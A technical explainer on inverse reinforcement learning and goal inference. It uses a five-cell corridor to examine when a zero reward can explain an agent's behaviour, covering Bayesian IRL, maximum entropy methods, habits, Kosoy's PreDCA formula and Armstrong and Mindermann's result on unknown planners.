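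Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the size of the reward instead. They describe the reward by weights on features and require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. They note that this excludes only the all-zero reward, since any other reward can be scaled to fit. With one feature per cell, however, a weight of 0.2 on every cell also meets the requirement. That reward is constant, so an observer using this rule can still conclude that the agent is indifferent.

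Limiting the size of rewards weakens the evidence against a reward of zero. Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampling algorithm works quickly requires rewards no larger than about 1/N, where N is the number of states. They argue that an observer can scale the rewards up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But if the largest reward allowed in the corridor is 1/5 and α = 1, four Rights favor a reward of 1/5 in cell 5 over zero by only 0.74 bits, compared with 2.67 bits for a reward of 1. Raising α to 5 would restore the 2.67 bits, but the bound on the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with α.

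### The sum in the denominator

The sum Σ_b exp(αQ*(s, b)) makes the probabilities of the actions in a state add up to 1. It depends on the reward, so the observer has to recalculate it for each reward. Unlike the denominator of Bayes' rule, it doesn't cancel when the observer compares two rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir write the likelihood with 1/Z in front and call Z a normalising constant. They drop Z in their proof about sampling and score a reward by α times the sum of the Q-values of the observed actions. For four Rights with α = 1, this gives the following scores.

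| Reward | Sum of Q-values | Likelihood with the denominator included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0.063 |
| 1 in cell 5 | 34.4 | 0.396 |
| 1 everywhere | 40 | 0.063 |

Without the denominator, a reward of 1 everywhere comes out about 270 times as probable as a reward in cell 5, because e^(40 − 34.4) is about 270. It would score highest whatever the agent did, since no Q-value can exceed 10 if rewards are at most 1. The zero reward would score far lower, but only because its Q-values are lower, since neither it nor a reward of 1 everywhere helps predict the agent's choices. With the denominator included, these two rewards each give the record a probability of 1/16.

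The theorem about sampling can still hold after the correction, because it covers only very small rewards. The correct score also varies little over that range, as the proof requires.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the observer uses a reward function that a designer has written as evidence of what the designer really wanted. The inference has the same kind of denominator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe its purpose as calibration, meaning that a reward gets no credit for raising the return of every path equally.

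*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) gives an example of inference without this calibration. A person shows a robot arm how to hold a cup, and the robot considers two possible rewards, one for holding it horizontally and one for holding it vertically. The horizontal reward gives lower scores overall, so even a perfectly horizontal cup scores −5 under it but −1.57 under the vertical reward. A robot that compares only these scores infers that the person wants the cup vertical, and it becomes more confident in this inference the more skilled it assumes the person is.

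They also simulated 100 people on each of three tasks (pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee), with each person giving three imperfect demonstrations. The method that ignored the denominator estimated the reward least accurately on every task. They prove that leaving out the denominator is safe if it has the same value for all rewards. For rewards given by weight vectors of length 1, this requires the feature totals of the possible paths to form a sphere centred at zero, which is true of few real tasks.

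Most later work on the Bayesian method writes the sum out in full, including Choi and Kim, Brown and Niekum, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Hoegerman and Losey list *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) among the methods that don't account for the sum, but that paper's formula includes it. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the original likelihood only as proportional to exp(αQ*), which is correct when comparing actions under one reward but not when comparing rewards.

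### What happens close to zero

Rewards can now be as close to zero as we like, so the observer can ask whether a small step away from zero would explain the record better. Take any pattern of rewards G, such as 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, and multiply it by a size t. The natural logarithm of the likelihood is then

Σ_i [αt Q*(s_i, a_i) − log Σ_b exp(αt Q*(s_i, b))]

with all Q-values calculated for G. At t = 0, every action has the same weight in the second term, so the slope there is

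α Σ_i [Q*(s_i, a_i) − average of Q*(s_i, b) over all actions b]

For each choice, the bracket is the advantage of the chosen action over the average action. The slope is positive if the expert's choices were, in total, better than average as measured by G. For the expert's four choices of Right and a reward in cell 5, the advantages are 0.69, 0.77, 0.86 and 0.45, so the slope is 2.77α. For a reward in cell 1, the slope is −2.65α.

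As t grows, the first term rises in a straight line and the second curves upwards, so the log-likelihood can only curve downwards. If its slope at zero is negative or flat, no multiple of G explains the record better than a zero reward does. If the slope is positive, a small enough multiple explains the record better, even if a larger one explains it worse. So a goal that predicts the expert's choices only slightly better than chance can still explain them better than a zero reward, provided the observer makes the reward small enough.

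Reversing the pattern from 1 in cell 1 to −1 in cell 1 changes the slope from −2.65α to 0.45α, instead of just flipping its sign. This is because an agent that wants to reach cell 1 has to plan its whole route there, while an agent that wants to avoid it only has to take care in the neighbouring cell. Choi and Kim prove that Q* has an ordinary gradient at almost every reward, but zero is an exception because all 32 policies tie there and each would give a different gradient.

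For the pacing agent from the earlier sections, the slope is 0 in every direction if the observer sees one choice in each cell. Each cell's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in the sum of advantages, so the values cancel. A reward of zero then has the highest likelihood of any reward on cells, as it did with a faultless expert.

Such exact cancellation is rare, however. An indifferent agent choosing at random does no better than average in the long run, but a finite record of its choices will nearly always show some pattern by chance. The reward with the highest likelihood is therefore nearly always non-zero, even for this agent.

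### How the prior can hold the answer at zero

Whether the most probable reward also moves away from zero depends on the shape of the prior. The logarithm of the Gaussian prior, −r²/(2σ²) plus a constant, is flat at r = 0, so any positive slope in the likelihood there moves the most probable reward away from zero. The logarithm of the Laplace prior, −|r|/(2σ) plus a constant, has a kink at r = 0 and a slope of −1/(2σ) for positive r, so the most probable reward stays at zero until α times the summed advantage exceeds 1/(2σ).

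Suppose that only the reward in cell 5 can vary, with α = 1 and σ = 0.25, so that the threshold is 2.

| Choices seen so far | Summed advantage | Most probable reward, Gaussian prior | Most probable reward, Laplace prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in cell 2 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Right in cells 2 and 3 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Right in cells 2 to 4 | 2.32 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Right in cells 2 to 5 | 2.77 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

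After one choice, an observer with the Gaussian prior reports a small reward in cell 5, even though an agent that chose by tossing a coin would go Right half the time. An observer with the Laplace prior reports one only after the third choice.

This caution weakens as the record gets longer. If an indifferent agent makes 100 choices in cell 3, there is a 38% chance that it goes Right at least 52 times, which is enough to push the summed advantage past 2. The resulting reward is tiny, about 0.02 for 52 Rights and 48 Lefts, but an observer who checks only whether the most probable reward is zero would say that the agent has a goal.

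Neither prior assigns any probability to a reward of exactly zero, so the position of the peak can't substitute for comparing zero with the other rewards.

### Maximum entropy methods

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. Like Abbeel and Ng, they describe a reward by weights θ on features, and look for behaviour that collects as much of each feature as the expert did. Many distributions over paths do so. They choose the one with the highest *entropy*, which is the most spread out and so adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the expert. In a world without chance, the probability of a path ζ with feature totals f_ζ is then

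P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, so if the weights are all zero, every path has the same probability.

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is the expert's feature totals minus the expected totals under the model. When all the weights are zero, the expected totals are the averages over all paths. Suppose the agent starts in cell 2 of the corridor and takes four steps, and each feature counts the steps that end in a given cell. An expert that always goes Right visits cell 5 twice. The average over the 16 possible paths is 0.19 visits, so the slope for cell 5 is 1.81. For cells 1 to 4, the slopes are −1.38, −1, 0.06 and 0.5.

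Every path makes four visits, so adding the same weight to every cell doesn't change the log-likelihood, and the five slopes therefore add up to 0. Unlike Q*, the log-likelihood is smooth at zero, so flipping the signs of a pattern of weights flips the sign of its slope. Zero weights are the best fit only if the expert's feature totals match those of random wandering.

In a small sample, the expert's totals will hardly ever match the average path's exactly. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire showing that if the observer asks for a match only within the uncertainty of the measured totals, the problem stays the same except for an added L1 penalty, which depends for each feature on how uncertain its total is. The penalty has the same kink as the Laplace prior, but the sampling error sets its strength. The weights stay at zero as long as the expert's totals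 are within the allowed uncertainty of the average path's, and this avoids the problem that a fixed threshold has with long records.

The two kinds of model can assign different probabilities to an indifferent agent's choices. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B. At the start, the traveller takes either path 3 or a road that later splits into paths 1 and 2. A maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of 1/3. A model that scores single actions gives path 3 a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. If the traveller takes path 3, encoding that choice under a reward of zero takes 1.58 bits with the first model and 1 bit with the second. The evidence against a reward of zero therefore depends on whether an agent without a goal picks evenly among actions or among whole paths. In the corridor, with a fixed number of steps and two actions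 in every cell, both models give an indifferent agent the same probabilities.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They tested the predictions on 7,403 held-out trips. The most likely path under the maximum entropy model matched 78.8% of the distance that drivers travelled, compared with 77.3% for the model based on single actions. The maximum entropy model also assigned higher probability to the drivers' actual paths, with an average log probability of −6.85 compared with −7.91.

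When actions have uncertain outcomes, spreading probability over whole paths creates a new problem. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the entropy of a path then includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the agent's choices. Maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. If part of the corridor were slippery, the observer would expect an agent with a reward of zero to seek out the slippery cells, and might conclude that an indifferent agent disliked slipping because it didn't seek them out. *Causal entropy* counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows at each step. Under this measure, an agent with a reward of zero chooses each action with equal probability in every cell, slippery or not.

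## What if an indifferent agent acts from habit instead of at random?

The case against a reward of zero depends on how an indifferent agent behaves. When all actions are equally good, the probability of the agent's choices depends only on its *tie-breaking rule*. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the agent picks at random, with equal probability for each action, and picks again at every step. But people who are indifferent often act from habit. Someone who doesn't care which of two doors to use will often use the same one every morning. An observer who expected a random choice each day would soon conclude, wrongly, that the person had a reason to prefer that door.

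### One random choice per state

An indifferent agent might instead pick an action at random the first time it enters a state and repeat that action on every later visit. Then only the first visit to each state adds evidence against a reward of zero, so the total cannot exceed |S| log₂|A| bits, where |S| is the number of states. In the corridor, this is the five-bit limit from before.

This limit matters most in small worlds. An open grid of 10 × 10 cells with four actions has a limit of 200 bits, which is enough to establish almost any simple goal. The walk along two sides of that grid took the agent through 18 different cells, so the record still needs all 36 bits under zero reward. If the agent had instead spent 18 moves pushing against the same wall, the record would need only 2 bits.

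### Simple habits

If one coin toss per cell sets the agent's habit, each of the corridor's 32 policies has probability 1/32, so always going Right is no more likely than any particular patternless mixture of Lefts and Rights. Real habits tend to be more regular. An observer who favors rewards with short descriptions can also favor tie-breaking rules with short descriptions.

One possible code uses one bit for "toss a coin at every step", two bits for "toss a coin once per cell", and three bits each for "always Right" and "always Left". The corresponding weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. The next table gives the total length of four explanations when the agent starts in cell 1 and always goes Right. As before, the zero reward takes 1 bit to describe and the reward in cell 5 takes 4 bits.

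| Explanation | After 3 choices | After 5 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward, coin at every step | 5 bits | 7 bits | 12 bits | 102 bits |
| Zero reward, coin once per cell | 6 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Zero reward, always Right | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| 1 in cell 5 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |

The reward in cell 5 leaves no ties on this route, so the observer doesn't have to specify a tie-breaking rule. Zero reward with the habit of always going Right takes 1 + 3 = 4 bits to describe, and the two explanations remain equally probable however many choices the observer sees. If the observer considers only these two rewards and adds up all the ways an indifferent agent could have produced the record, the posterior probability of zero reward settles at about 52%. If the agent instead tossed a coin at every step, that probability would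 be below 1% after ten choices.

In general, the evidence against a reward of zero stops growing near the length of the shortest habit that reproduces the behaviour. The simplicity prior penalises that habit once for its length. The habit then predicts everything the agent does in the same surroundings, so a longer record adds no further evidence.

Habits also make the choice of language more important. If an indifferent agent tosses a coin at every step, evidence against zero keeps accumulating, and two observers with different languages eventually agree. If it can act from habit, their disagreement can last forever. For example, if "always Right" took five bits instead of three, the reward in cell 5 would stay four times as probable as that habit, however many more times the agent pushed against the wall.

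### Changing the layout

To tell a habit from a goal, the observer has to put the agent where the two lead to different actions. The observer can again add cells 6 and 7 to the corridor and start the agent in cell 6. There, the habit leads the agent to go Right, while a reward in cell 5 leads it to go Left.

DeepMind's *Discovering Agents* uses this idea to define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In the corridor, the observer could swap the effects of the two buttons. An agent that wants to reach cell 5 would start pressing the other button, although it might need a few steps to notice the change. An agent with a habit would keep pressing the same button and reach the opposite end.

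A single change to the setup may not be enough, because a slightly longer habit may still fit the agent's choices. Suppose the reward comes from a dish of food, and the observer moves the dish before each trial. "Always Right" now fails about half the time, but "step towards the dish" is nearly as short and works in every open corridor. The observer could then put the dish behind a barrier, so that the quickest route starts with a step away from it. The new habit also fails, and it needs another exception for each new shape of barrier. The description of the reward stays the same length, because the agent works out the detours by planning. Varying the agent's circumstances therefore gives much more evidence against a reward of zero than repeating the same trial.

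The zero reward still can't fall behind R by much more than the length of a planning program, because one possible habit is "do whatever an agent with reward R would do". The same limit applied to the behaviour-copying reward. R can gain a lead that large only in a world so varied that no shorter habit would produce the same choices. In the corridor, "always Right" produces the same choices as planning, so the goal gains no lead over the zero reward.

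Adding cells to the corridor also fails to separate the habit from a reward for pressing Right, since both lead the agent to press Right in every cell. The observer can tell them apart if one press prevents later ones. Suppose pressing Right in cell 6 jams the Right button permanently. An agent rewarded for pressing Right would get 1 from that press and nothing afterwards. If it instead alternates forever between going Left in cell 6 and Right in cell 5, it gets a discounted total of 4.7. It should therefore go Left in cell 6, while the agent with the habit presses Right and jams the button.

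### Kosoy's formula

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed a way of inferring goals that compares the agent's policy with others it might have followed. It belongs to a plan called PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", in which an AI would work out what its user wants and then help. *PreDCA*, a summary of the plan, gives the formula as

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(-K(U)) / Pr_π[U(π) ≥ U(π*)]

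Here U is a utility function, which plays the same role as a reward function, π* is the agent's actual policy, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The denominator is the probability that a policy π drawn at random scores at least as high on U as π*. Kosoy uses losses instead of utilities, so the inequality is reversed in her version. She has described the formula as a best guess, and expects that some formula of this kind is correct.

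Under zero utility, every policy does equally well, so the denominator is 1 and zero's score is its prior weight, 2^(-K(0)). Another utility function's score rises relative to zero's if few policies do as well under it as the agent's policy. Suppose the agent starts in cell 1 of the original corridor and always goes Right, and the observer gives all 32 policies equal weight. Only one policy, the agent's own, does as well under the reward in cell 5, so that reward scores 2^(-4) × 32 = 2, while zero scores 2^(-1) × 1 = 1/2.

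The ratio of four to one is the same as under one coin toss per cell. The two match because, for an agent that acts optimally, the denominator is the share of policies that are optimal, so dividing by it gives the same Bayes factor as counting optimal policies.

The two methods differ when the agent does badly. With a likelihood for a faultless expert, a single step Left would rule out the reward in cell 5. The other method counts how many of the 32 policies do at least as well as the agent's by that reward. If the agent goes Right in cells 1 to 4 but Left in cell 5, it moves back and forth between the last two cells. Only two policies do at least as well, so the reward still gains a factor of 16. If the agent always goes Left, all 32 do at least as well and the denominator is 1. The behaviour then supports the reward in cell 5 as much as it supports zero, and that reward is less probable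 only because its description is longer.

The denominator resembles a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance alone. One divided by a p-value overstates the evidence compared with a Bayes factor. If an indifferent agent tosses a coin once per cell, the Bayes factor of any other reward over zero averages 1. For the reward in cell 5, Kosoy's factor is 32 for one policy, 16 for another and 1 for the remaining 30, which averages 2.4. The formula therefore somewhat overstates the evidence that an indifferent agent has a goal, although the three extra bits that this reward needs more than offset the excess here.

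The factor 2^(-K(U)) gives less weight to utility functions that merely describe what the agent did. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, gives the example of Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, in that order, from a large basket. "Pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits her choices perfectly, but "pick red things" is much shorter, so the factor gives it more weight.

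### Which policies to average over

The formula doesn't specify how to draw the random policy. One reader asked about this in the comments on *PreDCA* and pointed out that weighting all sequences of actions equally could favour a utility that equals 1 if the agent acts exactly as a copy of its brain would, and 0 otherwise.

If the agent has N actions and takes n steps, only one of the N^n possible sequences does as well by the copying utility as the agent does. The copying utility therefore gains n log₂N bits over the zero utility. This gain grows with every step, but the description of the brain has a fixed length. Once n log₂N exceeds that length by enough, the copying utility scores higher than the zero utility.

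The copying utility can also overtake the person's real goals as an explanation. People rarely pursue their goals perfectly, which means many other sequences of actions would serve those goals at least as well as what they actually did. No other sequence scores as well under the copying utility. The copying utility therefore gains more support per step, and over a long enough life this outweighs the penalty for its longer description.

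A second commenter agreed and argued that the problem arises even without a compact description of the brain. The commenter reasoned that copying one more action adds one symbol to the utility function and divides the denominator by N, so the score grows without limit whenever N is more than 2. But this treats a symbol as one bit, and picking out one of N actions takes log₂N bits. The added length of a plain list therefore lowers the score by the same factor as the smaller denominator raises it. Copying raises the score only if the behaviour has a pattern that makes it shorter to describe than to list.

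The second commenter proposed drawing policies from a simplicity prior, which makes short policies more likely. The draw then produces the agent's own policy with a probability of about 2^(-K(π*)), so the chance of drawing a policy at least as good as the agent's is at least that high. No utility can therefore gain more than about K(π*) bits. The copying utility has to describe the policy, so its description takes nearly as many bits as it can gain. A short utility can still gain more bits than its description takes if the policies that score well under it all have long descriptions.

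Using simplicity weights amounts to assuming that an indifferent agent follows simple habits. If always going Right has a weight of 1/8, the reward in cell 5 scores 2^(-4) × 8 = 1/2, the same score as a reward of zero, so the two tie again, as they did in the table of habits.

Kosoy also measures how agent-like a system is by taking the negative logarithm of the formula's denominator and subtracting K(U). With equal weights on policies, the agent that always goes Right scores 5 − 4 = 1 bit for the reward in cell 5 and 0 − 1 = −1 bit for the reward of zero. With simplicity weights, it scores −1 bit for both rewards.

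In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy develops this into the *algorithmic descriptive agency measure*, which searches for a utility function and a set of prior beliefs that together have a short description and under which the policy does well. Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A policy as short as "always Right" therefore can't score high, even if the agent wants to be in cell 5.

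Kosoy expects the inferred utility to depend heavily on the choice of language for most systems, since "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock", but she hopes it becomes stable for policies with very high scores. Her first precise conjecture was that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must be nearly equivalent. This was false as stated, though other versions may hold. She also conjectures that random policies rarely score high.

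### Agents and devices

A habit can look like a goal when a measure of goal-directedness uses random behaviour as its baseline. MacDermott and colleagues compare a utility function's predictions with uniform guessing, so an agent that always goes Right out of habit scores a full bit per decision, as if it wanted cell 5. Xu and Rivera draw one random policy and keep it, so repeating a choice adds nothing to the score, but a simple habit can still look purposeful.

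Orseau and colleagues use a baseline that can learn habits. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. The second kind of explanation can be a poor one. For example, supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. They call a system a *device* if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an *agent* if a goal does. They give the two explanations equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule. A device makes the same predictions as an agent with zero reward and a habit.

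The test system is a triangle that can move in four directions through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle responds only to its last move and to what is in front of it: a wall, an empty cell or one of the four colours. That makes 24 situations and about 3 × 10^14 possible deterministic rules. If an indifferent system picked an action once for each situation and then always repeated it, the evidence against a reward of zero would never exceed 48 bits.

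Orseau and colleagues let devices have lapses, so their model learns each response gradually. On the first visit to a situation, every action has probability 1/4. If the triangle then keeps taking the same action there, the probability of that action rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. A hundred repetitions in one situation take about 17 bits to encode, compared with 200 bits if the triangle chose at random each time. Because lapses remain possible, the number of bits keeps growing with further repetitions, but very slowly.

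If the triangle is an agent, it wants to reach one of the four balloons, each with a prior probability of 1/4. It makes mistakes at a fixed rate ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so the model averages over all values from 0 to 1.

For several runs, the table gives the negative natural logarithm of the run's probability under each explanation. Lower values are better, and a difference of 0.69 is one bit. The last column, which is not from Orseau and colleagues, gives the value under a reward of zero with a fresh random choice at every step, or n ln 4 for n steps.

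| Behaviour | Device | Agent with one of four goals | Zero reward, random choices (added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.39 per step |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 34.7 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 91.5 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 138.6 |

On the straight run, the goal explanation beats the device explanation by about 10 bits. It also beats the random-choice explanation if the run takes nine steps or more.

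When the triangle runs in circles, an observer who ignored habits and compared only the four goals with random choices would favour random choices, even though the behaviour is perfectly regular. The device explanation beats random choices by 24 bits. When the triangle follows the walls, the device explanation beats the goals by an even wider margin than for circling, with a score of 20.09 compared with 45.55, where lower is better.

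The slow route is the best evidence that a goal can explain behavior better than habit. The triangle takes nearly twice as many steps as it needs, yet the goal explanation beats random choices by 28 bits. Allowing for habits cuts that lead to 17 bits, which still gives odds of about 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the wasted steps.

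With only two explanations to choose from, the posterior for the random run is 92% for the device and 8% for the agent, although neither describes the triangle well. If random choices were a third explanation with the same prior, its posterior would be about 95%. A flexible model of habits can imitate random behaviour, but its marginal likelihood is lower than that of the random model because it has to learn from the data that there is no pattern.

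Zero reward isn't among the goals in these experiments, and the formula for mistakes would mishandle it if it were added. The formula gives the optimal actions a total probability of 1 − ε and the other actions ε. Under zero reward every action is optimal, so the probabilities add up to 1 − ε instead of 1. Averaging over ε then divides the likelihood of an n-step record by n + 1. For the random run, this would raise zero reward's score, where lower is better, from 138.6 to 143.2, and the device explanation would wrongly score better.

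The more common error rule avoids this problem by letting the agent choose among all actions when it errs, including the best ones, so each action keeps a probability of 1/4 under zero reward. Orseau and colleagues chose their version because it makes the average over ε easy to calculate.

A habit can also be the better explanation because the list of goals is too restrictive. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. If the agent must keep the same goal throughout, the agent explanation scores 92.14 and the device explanation scores 64.49, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), the agent explanation's score falls to 30.30, so the triangle looked like a device only because the observer had assumed that goals never change.

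These comparisons don't penalise planning, because the model works out the best route to each balloon in advance. Orseau and colleagues recognise that this can bias the result when the prior on devices also penalises computing time. Devices would then be penalised for calculations that agents make without penalty, and almost anything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on goals, so that a goal with a description of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(-2ℓ). They give no reason for choosing a factor of two, though the choice could decide a close case. In the corridor, it would raise the penalty on the reward in cell 5 from 4 bits to 8, making the habit of always going Right the more probable explanation.

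## Can the zero reward return when the expert's rationality is unknown?

A reward of zero can remain a possible explanation if the agent is indifferent and acts out of habit. But people who do want something also pursue it badly, because they forget, procrastinate, misjudge the odds or give up halfway. An observer who doesn't know how rational a person is has to infer their rationality and their reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann show that zero can then explain the person's behavior again, as can every other reward.

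They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is the *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill and biases. A pair is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. To keep the problem simple, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would add nothing.

The likelihood of the policy under a reward is then

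P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

If a planner p maps each reward to exactly one policy, P(π | R, p) is 1 when p(R) = π and 0 otherwise. The likelihood of π given R is therefore the total prior weight of the planners that map R to π, and it is undefined without a prior over planners. The likelihood for a faultless expert puts all the weight on one planner, which picks evenly among the best actions.

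### Any reward can explain any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns π. In the corridor, the planner "always go Right" returns the same policy for a reward in cell 5, a reward in cell 1 and a reward of zero. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward. Behaviour can therefore rule out planners that never produce π, but it can't rule out any reward, including zero.

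Observing the expert in new environments doesn't solve this problem. Amin and Singh's experiments narrow down the possible rewards of an agent that always behaves optimally, but a planner that ignores the reward can assign a separate policy to each new environment.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the person's behalf. The *regret* of a policy under R is the value of the best policy minus the policy's own value. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017, which says that for any policy a helper follows, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Let D be that largest regret, and suppose policy π' has it under reward R. If the helper's policy falls at least D/2 short of the best policy under R, the bound holds under R. Otherwise the helper's policy does more than D/2 better than π'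 under R, so it does more than D/2 worse than π' under −R, and its regret under −R exceeds D/2. In the corridor, with rewards between −1 and 1 for each action and a discount factor of 0.9, D is 20, so a helper who can't rule out any reward risks a regret of at least 10.

One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft saw little new in this part, since Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem in a setting where the observed reward is corrupted. The reviewer thought the new contribution was the claim that a simplicity prior doesn't help.

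### Three pairs that fit every policy

A simplicity prior is the usual remedy when too many hypotheses fit. Here it would give each planner-reward pair (p, R) a weight of 2^(-K(p, R)), so a contrived planner would lower a pair's weight by making its description longer. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy on three pairs that they can build from any policy. One uses the *greedy* planner p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Another uses its negative, −p_g. They define the negative of any planner p by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

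| Pair | Planner | Reward | Reading of an agent that always goes Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Returns π for any reward | Zero everywhere | It wants nothing and goes Right regardless |
| (p_g, R_π) | Greedy | The behaviour-copying reward | It likes pressing Right, and does so |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Greedy for the worst | The behaviour-copying reward with its sign reversed | It hates pressing Right, and does so |

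All three explanations predict the same button presses. A helper who believed the first would see no reason to do anything, one who believed the second would help the agent press Right, and one who believed the third would try to stop it.

### Why a simplicity prior keeps them

The argument compares the length of each pair with the length of the policy itself, K(π).

Any compatible pair (p, R) determines the policy π. Adding the short instruction "apply p to R" to a program that prints p and R gives a program for π, so K(π) can't exceed K(p, R) by more than a few bits. Conversely, adding a few bits to a program for π gives a program for any of the pairs in the table. For (p_π, 0), the added instructions are "ignore the input and return π" and "the reward is 0". For the copying reward, they are "give reward 1 if the action matches π" and "choose the action with the highest reward".

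Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if conversions like these never add more than c bits. They prove that in such a language, each of the three pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair compatible with π. They also prove that (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in length by at most c bits, since negating both parts twice restores the original. So if a sensible account of someone's goals fits their behaviour, then so does an account in which they want the opposite and are just as bad at getting it as the first account says they are good at getting what they want.

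The proofs assume a reasonable language, since a specially designed one could make the intended pair the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a prior that penalises computing time, but this doesn't count against (p_π, 0), which takes about as long to run as π itself. Penalising the complexity of only one half of the pair doesn't help either, since zero is the simplest reward and the greedy planner is among the simplest planners. Requiring the two halves to have similar lengths would exclude the pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses p_π in some states and the copying reward in others.

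However, pairs within c bits of each other can still differ greatly in probability. A ten-bit lead means odds of about 1,000 to 1. The proofs show that the unwanted pairs rank near the top, but not which pair ranks first.

The corridor example shows what happens to the zero reward when the expert's planner is unknown. As before, the zero reward takes one bit to encode, and a reward of 1 in a single cell takes four. The observer considers two planners. The first chooses the best action and tosses a coin to break ties, and it takes one bit to encode. The second always goes Right, whatever the reward, and takes four. The agent goes Right a hundred times, and we assume that the reward in cell 5 is the only one in the code that makes Right the single best action at every step.

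| Reward | Weight with the planner that does what is best | Weight with the planner that always goes Right | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | Almost 0 | 1/32 | 33% |
| 1 in cell 5 | 1/32 | 1/256 | 38% |
| 1 in cell 1 | 0 | 1/256 | 4% |
| All others | Almost 0 | 6/256 | 25% |

With only the first planner, the zero reward would have negligible probability by now. The second planner ignores the reward, so it predicts the record equally well for every reward and leaves them in the proportions of their prior, which gives zero a probability of one half. Even the reward in cell 1 regains probability, whereas a habit that the expert follows when indifferent could restore only the zero reward. Another thousand presses would barely change these figures.

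### Is the intended pair longer than the policy?

The prior could still single out the intended pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's goals and failings, if that pair were the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is clearly longer than the degenerate pairs, but they support this only with informal arguments.

One argument is that the intended pair contains a lot of detail about bias. In an experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person must specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer could use the intended pair to calculate how far the person falls short in every state. For the pairs in the table, the result is trivial, because the shortfall is always zero for two of them and the same at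 every step for the third.

People also disagree about what counts as rational. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one decomposition over another therefore seems to take information that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that turns behaviour into preferences, without finding one.

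The reviewer who doubted the novelty of the first theorem also wanted stronger support for this step. The draft assumed that the facts about bias stay complex even for someone who knows the policy, and it set no upper limit on the constants. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer accepted that the assumption was plausible.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objects that none of this shows that the intended pair is longer than the *shortest* description of the policy. Perhaps the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour is to run their actual planner on their reward. The pair (p_π, 0) would then have to contain that planner and reward, plus an instruction to treat the result as a planner, which would make it slightly longer than the intended pair. Everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove is consistent with this. A pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to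 generate a complicated policy. It can also contain information that the policy lacks, since every method of producing something contains more information than the product.

Kokotajlo compares the problem with physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty beginning and a law that lists every event. Physicists have not found the true laws either, but few of them conclude that simplicity is a useless guide.

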